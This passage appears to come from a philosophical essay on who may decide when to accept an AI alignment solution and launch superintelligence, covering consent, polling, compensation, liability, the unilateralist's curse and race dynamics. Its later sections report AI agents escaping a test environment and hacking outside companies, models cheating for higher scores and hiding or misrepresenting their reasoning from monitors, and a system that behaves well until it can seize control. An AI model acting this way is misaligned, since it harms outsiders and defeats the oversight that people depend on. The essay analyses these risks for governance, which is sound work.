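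Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, raises the same difficulty because its effects would also reach everyone. Wong adds in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that people who do not exist yet cannot consent. Consent also has to be informed, and nobody can explain to the public the effects of a plan that scientists do not understand. Even people who understand the plan may want an option that a yes-or-no question leaves out, such as a later launch or an AI system that only does medical research.

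### Consent without asking

Wong examines two substitutes for asking everyone for consent. The first is implied consent, which officials infer from what people do in a similar situation. For instance, if people willingly accept the risk of one technology, officials might conclude that they would accept another equally dangerous one. Wong objects that such comparisons require an objective measure of risk, and that people apply different values when shopping than they do elsewhere. The method also gives a lot of power to the experts who decide which situations are similar.

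The use of AI products does not show that the public has accepted the risks of AI, because most people do not use generative AI and users cannot consent for anyone else. Use is weak evidence of consent even among users, because refusing to use a chatbot does not reduce a person's risk of extinction the way refusing to fly avoids the risk of a crash. People who think AI development is dangerous therefore still have a reason to use AI products, especially if their employer expects them to.

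The other substitute is hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Surgeons rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. Bostrom's timing models could support a similar argument, since they calculate which launch date would suit people who wanted long and healthy lives.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, a court could not fairly make them sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Wong adds that hypothetical consent may be redundant, because if a launch would be good for people, that is already a reason for it.

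In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent by separating two things people want from autonomy: living by their own values and having the final say. Hypothetical consent can help with the first, because surgeons who know what an unconscious patient cared about can respect it, but it cannot give anyone the final say. Most people alive today can answer for themselves, so there is little excuse for guessing what they would agree to. Hypothetical consent may still be the best option available for infants and future people, though it is hard to imagine future people agreeing to a serious risk of never existing.

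### What people say when asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

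The Statement makes public support a separate condition, so the public could keep refusing a solution even after scientists agreed it worked. The Statement does not define "strong" or say whether the public means Americans or everyone in the world.

The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. According to the polling firm's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. The description mentioned scientific discoveries beyond human reach, the enormous benefits supporters expected and the extreme risks critics warned of. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop such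 systems, 34% wanted development only after confirmation that it would be safe and controllable, and just 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

Fifty-eight percent of respondents said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. The poll asked about each reason separately, so many people must have agreed with both. It did not ask how much risk they would accept for a cure, or how many years they would wait to reduce the risk.

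Polls from 2026 also find that most Americans want more caution.

- Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The polling centre's own summary, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten want the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control.
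- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

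The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, whom a polling company recruited through opt-in online panels. Respondents had to choose between pairs of policies, and the answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
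| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| The same ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban falls from 63% to 21% when people can choose standards instead. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which sounds much like the ban. Advocates of waiting could cite the 82%, and advocates of continuing under supervision the 66%. Most voters seem to want proof of safety before superintelligence, but not a halt to all progress until then.

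### Old people, patients and poor countries

Voters aged 65 and over were the most worried age group in the AI Policy Institute's survey, with 73% more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. In Bryson Gillette's poll, people who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions were also older than average, and supporters were younger. If older people thought as Bostrom's models assume, they would be the most eager for powerful AI, because they have the least time to wait for it.

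These results count against anyone who claims to speak for old people when arguing for an early launch. They do not refute the models, because neither poll asked about accepting risk in exchange for a longer life. Old people may doubt that new treatments would arrive in time for them, or care more about their grandchildren's safety than their own lifespan.

No published survey seems to have asked seriously ill people how much risk to everyone they would accept for an earlier chance of a cure. This is a large gap, because people who argue for speed most often do so on behalf of patients. Polls of the general public cannot fill this gap, since healthy people could easily guess wrong about what patients want. Even some AIDS activists changed their minds about how strict drug trials should be.

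Evidence from outside the United States is mostly about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 28,333 adults in other countries, by telephone in places such as Japan and Germany and face to face in places such as India and Brazil. New Space Economy (2026) reports that 50% of respondents in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 48% in Brazil, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Wealth explains only part of the difference, since concern was much lower in South Korea than in Brazil, which is poorer.

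Wealth is more clearly linked to knowledge of AI. Futurism reports from the same survey that about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Low concern in India may therefore reflect unfamiliarity as much as approval. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* shows that trust in AI was highest in India and Nigeria. However, the institute's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase in its survey, while excitement rose by only 2 points.

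A more recent poll by the British firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). Neither this poll nor Pew's included any low-income countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, write that no standardised global data exist yet, and that Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is now asking about AI in more than 140 countries.

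In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Nobody has measured whether such a majority exists, but the American polls suggest that it does not in the United States, where much of the development takes place. Häggström also wants democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, so a poll would not be enough. Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as prominent in the American races of autumn 2026, but a voter can oppose a local data centre without having a view on superintelligence.

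### Can a majority decide for everyone?

Suppose one passenger in the taxi is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the far side of the bridge. The patient wants the driver to jump, and the other two passengers do not. In a real taxi, the driver could let them out first. If the doors were locked, most people would probably think the two healthy passengers would be entitled to refuse a serious risk of death, but not a trivial one if the patient would otherwise die.

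Voting doesn't account for this difference, because each vote counts the same however much the voter has at stake. In the example from the discussion of contractualism, 300 million patients would each lose an average of 3 years of life if people waited five years. Suppose now that the wait reduces the risk of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points. Each healthy person with 40 years left would gain about two weeks of life from waiting. If everyone voted in their own interest, the healthy would win by about 26 to 1, although the patients' total loss would be nearly three times the healthy people's total gain.

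A majority that hopes to gain from a launch can be just as unfair. Suppose 60% of people would gain a year of expected life, and the other 40%, like the subsistence farmer, would lose about five months and gain nothing. The majority would vote to launch. They can accept the danger to themselves, but they cannot consent for the minority, and the launch still fails Hansson's test for each person in that minority.

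Voters who refuse a working solution can correct their mistake by voting again next year, though too late for patients who have died in the meantime, while voters who accept a failed one may never vote again. This difference is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for acceptance, as Häggström does. It is also a reason to put a time limit on each refusal, so that voters have to look at the evidence again and do not forget about the patients.

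### Paying people for a risk

When consent is impractical, a developer could instead compensate the people it endangers. Compensation was one of Nozick's two solutions to the paralysis problem. It must be full, leaving the victims no worse off than if the action had never happened. Nozick did not want to allow every harmful act on these terms, partly because people would still fear assault even if they knew that attackers always paid their victims. Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) argues that a duty to compensate also faces significant practical problems.

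The timing of the payment matters too. Endörfer returns to Jeb, the Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, and supposes that he loses an arm to falling debris. Airlines could pay $500,000 to each of the ten or so people debris injures, or 50 cents in advance to each of the 10 million people at risk. Both schemes cost about $5 million. Ex ante contractualists have no reason to prefer the first, because both are worth the same to Jeb before the accident. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the 50 cents already compensated him.

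Ex ante contractualists can reply that everyone has a duty to help Jeb after the accident, whatever he received before it. Endörfer thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If the help is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can allow air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of forbidding less. If the help is only a ride to hospital, the view is still callous.

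Endörfer concludes that ex post contractualists can permit many risky activities as long as victims are compensated enough afterwards. But money cannot compensate a person for their own death. He suggests that people may choose the option with fewer deaths when deaths are likely whether or not they allow an activity. Ambulances may break traffic rules because they save more people than they kill, but not to deliver medicine for a cold. This reasoning could help a developer who shows that a launch would save more lives than it endangers, but it would justify the launch by comparing deaths, without compensating anyone.

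When a company causes a fatal accident, a court can order it to pay the victim's family, but extinction would leave no family, company or court. A launch that killed only some people would leave survivors to compensate, but the developer would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid them all.

Payment in advance would still be possible. It would not be callous here in the way Endörfer describes, because nobody would withhold help from a victim who could still use it. But at $10 million per life, paying everyone for a 1% risk of death would cost several times the world's annual output. Some people would also refuse at any price, so paying them would mean forcing both the risk and the payment on them.

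### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should make developers pay damages for the risk of extinction in advance, since no one could collect them after an extinction. In one of his examples, a company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the incident is also evidence that the company deployed a system it could not control, which might have done something far worse. Weil would add punitive damages for that larger danger.

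In a simple version, let *r* be the risk of extinction from a deployment, *H* the value of everything lost in extinction and *q* the chance that the deployment leads to a near miss for which someone sues. The developer's expected payment matches the expected loss from extinction when

punitive damages = *rH*/*q*.

At $10 million per life, *H* is $80 quadrillion for the people alive today. If *r* is one in a million and *q* is 10%, the damages are $800 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was on its first day of trading, could in principle pay that. If *r* is about 1 in 460,000, the damages would equal the company's entire value, and it would pay nothing more for taking a greater risk. If *r* is 1%, the damages are $8 quadrillion, more than 60 times the world's annual output.

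Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy dangerous systems, and the more dangerous the system, the more cover they would need. This would let courts award larger sums and give insurers a reason to examine an alignment solution before anyone relies on it. A developer who could not find an insurer would have to wait. But insurers would base their premiums on the risk of near misses, since they would never have to pay for extinction. Their judgement would be a good guide only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes.

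That condition might fail in the most dangerous case, where a system behaves well until it has enough power to take control. Before then, there would be no near misses or lawsuits, and the insurance premium would be low. American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's losses would be constitutional. Weil's proposal is therefore most useful against small risks that give some warning.

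### Sharing the gains in advance

Developers could also improve everyone's prospects by promising them part of the profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The commitment costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, so companies may be more willing to sign early. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

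A company whose profits reached 2% of world output, about $2.4 trillion, would owe roughly $250 billion a year under this schedule, or about $31 for each person alive. At $10 million per life, one year's payment would compensate each person for about a 1 in 320,000 risk of death. The money would mean much more to a subsistence farmer than to a shareholder, but it would not come close to offsetting a 1% risk of death.

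Sam Altman suggested a public fund in 2021. Large American companies would pay a yearly tax, in shares, worth 2.5% of their market value. Landowners would pay a similar tax, and every American adult would receive part of the fund. He estimated that each might get $13,500 a year within a decade. This is far more than $31 because the plan would tax the whole American economy and divide the money among about 250 million people. The fund would pay nothing to the other 97% of humanity, who would face the same danger.

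Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no such national limit, but the $74 billion it held on 23 November 2026 would come to about $9 per person worldwide. At the same value of life, this would compensate each person for a risk of death of roughly one in a million.

These plans pay out only if the launch succeeds, so none of them insures people against failure. They can make a launch fairer by giving the farmer a share of the success. They do this best when recipients have an enforceable right to the money, which the founders' revocable pledges do not provide. Handing out shares before a launch would do more, because people could sell them immediately, but it would also give the public a financial reason to accept a solution early, as developers already have.

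### What is owed to people who die waiting

If a delay is justified, nobody has wronged the patients who die during it. They may still have a claim to help, because they bear most of the burden of keeping everyone else safe. Nozick recognised a similar claim for a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. The driver might never have had an accident, so he thought the people made safer by the ban should make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. He did not think anyone owed compensation to a person forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers.

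A developer who wants to launch on weak evidence is closer to the roulette player and has little claim to compensation for lost profits. Patients have a stronger claim, because they endanger nobody and the delay may take away their only chance of a cure. Endörfer's broad use of "compensation" covers them too, since it includes anything owed to someone who suffers under a justified policy, even if nobody did wrong. Steigleder's account of rights also includes positive duties to help, which remain even when the helper has a good reason to refuse one particular kind of help.

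Vaccine injury compensation is a working precedent. The United States pays people injured by certain vaccines without requiring proof of fault, and funds the payments with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. Nearly everyone benefits from vaccination, so everyone who is vaccinated helps compensate the few it harms. Nobody can identify the individual victims of a delay in accepting an alignment solution, so compensation for them would have to go to whole groups, such as everyone with a particular disease.

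Earlier access to narrower AI tools is one suitable form of compensation. A patient can give informed consent to a drug designed by a specialised AI system, because the danger falls almost entirely on the patient. A 2018 American law already lets people with life-threatening illnesses try some drugs after only the first stage of testing, if they have run out of approved treatments. Governments that hold back superintelligence could extend this freedom.

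Funding medical research is another form of compensation, and it can change whether the delay is justified. In the earlier contractualist example, the patient's 10% chance of a cure gave them a complaint of 3 years against waiting, compared with the healthy person's 0.32 years against accepting. If research with narrower tools gave the patient a 9% chance of the same benefit during the wait, their complaint would fall to 0.3 years, and even the ex ante test would favour waiting. That is a demanding target, since the research would have to do almost as well as superintelligence. A smaller improvement would still reduce what the patient loses by waiting.

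The money need not be a serious obstacle. Contributing 0.1% of the world's output would raise about $120 billion a year, more than twice the budget of the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research. Rich countries should pay most of it, because they can best afford to and are home to most of the companies that create the danger.

Research would come too late for a patient with two months to live. Pain relief, existing treatment and a place in a trial that has already begun could reach them in time.

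## When any one of several developers can accept for all

Compensating patients for a delay achieves little if one developer launches while the others wait. Any developer able to build a powerful enough system can, in effect, accept an alignment solution for the whole world. Häggström worries that ambition and a sense of destiny might lead someone in Amodei's position to launch without asking the rest of humanity. But even if every developer were modest and cared only about the common good, several acting separately would launch too often.

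### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person independently estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and takes it if they think it would. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. A harmful action will happen if even one person overestimates its value by enough, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

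They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates the item's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

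If each of *N* developers has an independent probability *e* of wrongly judging an unsound alignment solution to be sound, the chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 41%. With two developers it is 19%, and with ten it is 65%. To lower the figure for five developers to 10%, each would have to reduce its chance of error to about 2%.

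### When developers make the same mistakes

AI developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar methods and hire from one another. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes two weaknesses in common methods. Training by trial and error can teach models to cheat for a higher score. Researchers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning.

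Suppose a flaw in a shared method sometimes fools all five developers at once, and their other mistakes are independent. The table keeps each developer's overall chance of error at 10% and varies how much of it comes from the shared flaw.

| Chance that the shared flaw fools everyone | At least one developer accepts | At least three accept | All five accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
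| 5% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared mistakes weaken the curse, since five developers who always err together are no more dangerous than one. But shared mistakes also make agreement much less reassuring. If their errors are independent, five developers will almost never all accept the same unsound solution, whereas a shared flaw can easily lead them all to accept it.

Sharing methods may also change the 10%. Good methods would lower it for everyone. But if a deceptive system could pass the industry's standard tests half the time, the chance of premature acceptance would be at least 50% even with a single developer.

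### Pooling, correcting and deferring

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three ways to lift the unilateralist's curse. The simplest is for the developers to share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. If the five developers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, acting on the average of their estimates cuts the chance of accepting the unsound solution from 41% to about 0.2%.

OpenAI took a small step of this kind in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Pachocki also wants developers to check each other's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Those checks would do more to lift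 the curse than the scores, because perplexity measures capability and is little evidence of whether an alignment solution works. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after its initial training and is hard to compare between companies, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

When people cannot share their evidence, they can still correct their own estimates. A developer's decision to accept makes a difference only if nobody else accepts, so each developer should consider what it would imply about the solution if all the others had refused. Suppose a solution has a 50% chance of working, and each of the five developers has a 10% chance of misjudging it either way. If one accepts and four refuse, the odds are 729 to 1 that the solution does not work. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, someone deciding alone should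 act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in collective action itself, since ideally rational people would allow for it. To do the same, real developers would need to know how many others could launch and how independent their judgements were, and to take seriously the possibility that they themselves are wrong.

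The last remedy lets people keep their own opinions but requires them to defer to the group when they act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would work because it leaves only one decision-maker. A majority vote is better because it also reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The suspension held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing the experiments.

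A vote among the people able to act can still be biased. People who thought a project was too dangerous may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so the voters will tend to be optimists. For example, a poll of the companies about to launch superintelligence would leave out any company that had decided against building it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may support this, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret American study of the Vietnam War, probably against the wishes of most colleagues who had access to it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction. History is also a poor guide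 to extinction, because nobody could have recorded a case in which one person's mistake killed everyone.

### The mirror case: any one of several can refuse

The curse works in reverse when an action needs everybody's approval. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If five bodies can each veto an alignment solution, and each has an independent 10% chance of rejecting a sound one, at least one of them will block a sound solution 41% of the time.

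Rules between these extremes make both errors less likely. The table is for five judges, each assumed to have a 10% chance of error in either direction.

| Votes needed for acceptance | Chance of accepting an unsound solution | Chance of blocking a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

The more developers who can accept an alignment solution on their own, the greater the harm from accepting one too early, which falls on everyone. Giving more bodies a veto increases the harm from accepting too late, which falls mainly on the sick, the old and the poor.

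The best rule depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If a solution has an even chance of working, requiring three votes gives the smallest expected loss when premature acceptance is at most nine times as harmful as belated acceptance. If it is between 9 and 729 times as harmful, requiring four votes is best. Giving every judge a veto makes sense only above 729 times, a ratio that is possible if extinction counts as the loss of all future generations.

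These figures also assume that the judges' errors are independent. If they are, a unanimous vote by five judges to accept leaves about a 1 in 59,000 chance that the solution is unsound, but a shared flaw with a 5% chance of fooling all five raises that to about 8%. In that case, adding a judge who uses different methods would help more than adding another who relies on the same tests.

A single government agency can already block access to a system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. Although the order was not a judgement about alignment, a similar one could keep a safe medical system from most of the world's patients.

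National agencies might each be able to block a launch at home, but a developer abroad could still go ahead. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that deferring to national laws can move the unilateralist's curse from individuals to countries, because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid. Patients in the countries that forbid the launch would then wait for help while still facing the danger.

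### The defence that a less careful rival will launch anyway

Developers often defend acting alone by saying that if they hold back, somebody more reckless will launch instead. On this view, the developer's alignment solution only has to be better than the rival's. The defence has four premises:

1. The rival is close to being able to launch.
2. The rival is less careful.
3. Launching first would stop the rival from launching.
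4. Launching first would not make the rival hurry.

A simple inequality combines them. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe from the developer's own launch and *r* the risk from the rival's. Let *c* be the chance that the rival launches if the developer waits, and *d* the chance that it launches if the developer goes first. Going first reduces the total risk only if, roughly,

*a* < (*c* − *d*)*r*.

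Suppose the developer's launch carries a 5% risk, the rival's launch carries a 20% risk, and the rival is 80% likely to launch if the developer waits. If going first cuts the rival's chance of launching to 40%, the right side of the inequality is 8%, which exceeds the developer's 5% risk, so the defence succeeds. If going first only cuts that chance to 70%, the right side is 2% and waiting is safer. The inequality leaves out the possibility that the developer launches later with a better solution. That would be another reason to wait if the delay made its launch safe enough.

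An American developer has close rivals at home, but the gap with China is harder to judge. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights are catching up. But Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power, the most important ingredient in frontier models, as substantial. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If that is right, governments could hold back Chinese developers by restricting chips, which is much safer than launching a system nobody fully trusts.

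There is less evidence that rivals are more reckless. Every developer can believe that all the others are more reckless than it is, but at most one can be right. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* against dismissing this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders have also publicly committed to caution. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

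Any developer can make such promises, and they are hard to check. Some developers probably are more careful than others, but a small difference in risk does not justify going first. If a developer's own launch carries a 5% risk and its rival's would carry 6%, the defence fails even if the rival was 80% likely to launch and going first would certainly stop it.

The weakest premise is that going first would stop the rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept building new models after the other's releases, and a second launch adds to the danger of the first. To prevent a rival's launch, a company would have to take over or disable the rival's computers. Altman has told employees about a scenario in which one firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. If a company did this, everyone's safety would depend on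 that company's alignment solution.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) largely concedes that a leading developer makes its rivals hurry, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic's strategy is to try to start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and making competitors want to copy them. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them.

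This could lower *r*, the risk from a rival's launch, even as competition raises *d*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence and he considers even its safety standards woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's account, a company can set a good example without being first. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that competition with China therefore does not justify skipping them.

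### Can one developer slow down alone?

Axios reports that by July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. The signatories argued that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. According to Fudan University, Anthropic likewise concluded in a 2026 report that a pause by a single developer would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

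Some developers have nevertheless slowed down a little. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face incident. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic said in November it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki's position as a promise that OpenAI will unilaterally stop scaling up its models when necessary, and a warning that it cannot solve the problem alone. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

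These delays are short, and a company in the lead may find it easier to delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Even so, the delays show that competition does not rule out all restraint.

If the companies mean what they say, each would prefer to slow down as long as the others did too. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would do best to race even if it knew the others had slowed down. The companies' problem is easier to solve, because each mainly needs proof that the others are keeping their word. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which could provide such proof if its competitors did the same.

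Until then, the unilateralist's curse also applies to this defence. Suppose its premises are false and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly believing them. There is again a 41% chance that at least one launches, this time to protect the world from the others.

### Accepting a system by using it internally

A company can accept a system's alignment solution without releasing the system, as Anthropic's internal use of Model 2 shows. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Companies that use a model to write their code and develop its successors already trust it with some of the work on which later safety depends.

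Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about their strongest unreleased models. Many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released, and the companies have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some people want to keep future models internal, while others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, because the agents responsible harmed outsiders during an internal test.

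Keeping a model inside the company prevents criminals and careless customers from misusing it and leaves fewer places where something can go wrong. But the company may demand less evidence of alignment before using it. If each of five developers had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing an unsound system but a 30% chance of wrongly relying on it internally, the chance that at least one relied on it would be 83%.

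Internal use can also leave the public with much of the risk and few of the benefits. If a misaligned model escaped or sabotaged its successors, people everywhere could suffer, but patients would benefit only if the company used the model for medical research or sold its results. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is little time to discover hidden misalignment, but with this rule Anthropic at least treats internal use as a decision that needs its own evidence.

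## What would give anyone the right to decide

Anthropic chose the 14 days itself. Even if that were the right length, someone in Peru or Pakistan could reasonably ask who gave a company in San Francisco the right to choose it. A developer that launches a sound system without asking anyone may save millions of lives and still have made a decision that belonged to others. A legislature with the right to decide can hold open hearings, approve a system on good evidence, and still turn out to be wrong.

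### Knowing best and being in charge

Developers understand their systems better than anyone else does, but that knowledge alone does not give them the right to decide when to accept an alignment solution. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that even producing demonstrably better results does not give someone authority. Similarly, a surgeon's skill does not entitle them to operate on a patient who refuses.

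Estlund accepts that some people know more than others, but he worries that reasonable people can disagree about who knows more. Experts on AI disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Daniel Viehoff, another philosopher, rejects rule by experts without doubting their expertise.

Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is more favorable to experts. On this view, an authority is legitimate when people who follow its instructions do better at what they already have reason to do. A patient can follow a pharmacist's directions without understanding the chemistry. But Raz requires that people be able to judge the authority's record for themselves. Developers have a record with chatbots and coding agents but none with superintelligence.

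The decision is also only partly technical. In the threshold formula, alignment researchers are the best people to estimate *p*, the probability that a solution works. They have no special knowledge of how to weigh *E* against *L*, such as whether ten more years for a sick grandmother can justify a small risk to her grandchildren. This division of labour is imperfect, because a researcher who decides how strict a test should be is already weighing the two errors. But it gives the public a role that requires no knowledge of computer science.

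### Lazar on private power

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that a company's power over outsiders can need the same kind of justification as a government's. He defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options or attitudes of someone who cannot do the same in return. Such power threatens people's freedom from wrongful interference, their standing as equals and their ability to run their society together. It can be permissible only if it serves a good enough purpose, follows proper procedures and belongs to someone with the right to use it.

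How strict these standards are depends on the stakes. If one person has power over another only because the other is in love with them, that power needs hardly any justification. The standards are strict when the stakes are high and the powerful party governs, which for Lazar means settling and enforcing the rules by which an institution works. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding whom to hold before trial. The chief executive of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to change how the program measures fairness.

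A developer could fairly argue that launching a system isn't governing by Lazar's definition, because it gives nobody orders, so his strictest standards may not apply directly. But Lazar thinks every kind of power over others has to meet some version of those standards, and no stakes are higher than everyone's survival. A company that controlled a working superintelligence might also soon set rules for many people.

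Lazar argues that the wider community must at least have authorised a person to act, even if that person is competent and follows fair procedures. Without that authorisation, the person directly affected may have no complaint, but everyone who should have shared in the decision does. If a company launched an AI without authorisation and it cured a patient, the patient might be grateful, while billions of others could object that the company had risked their lives.

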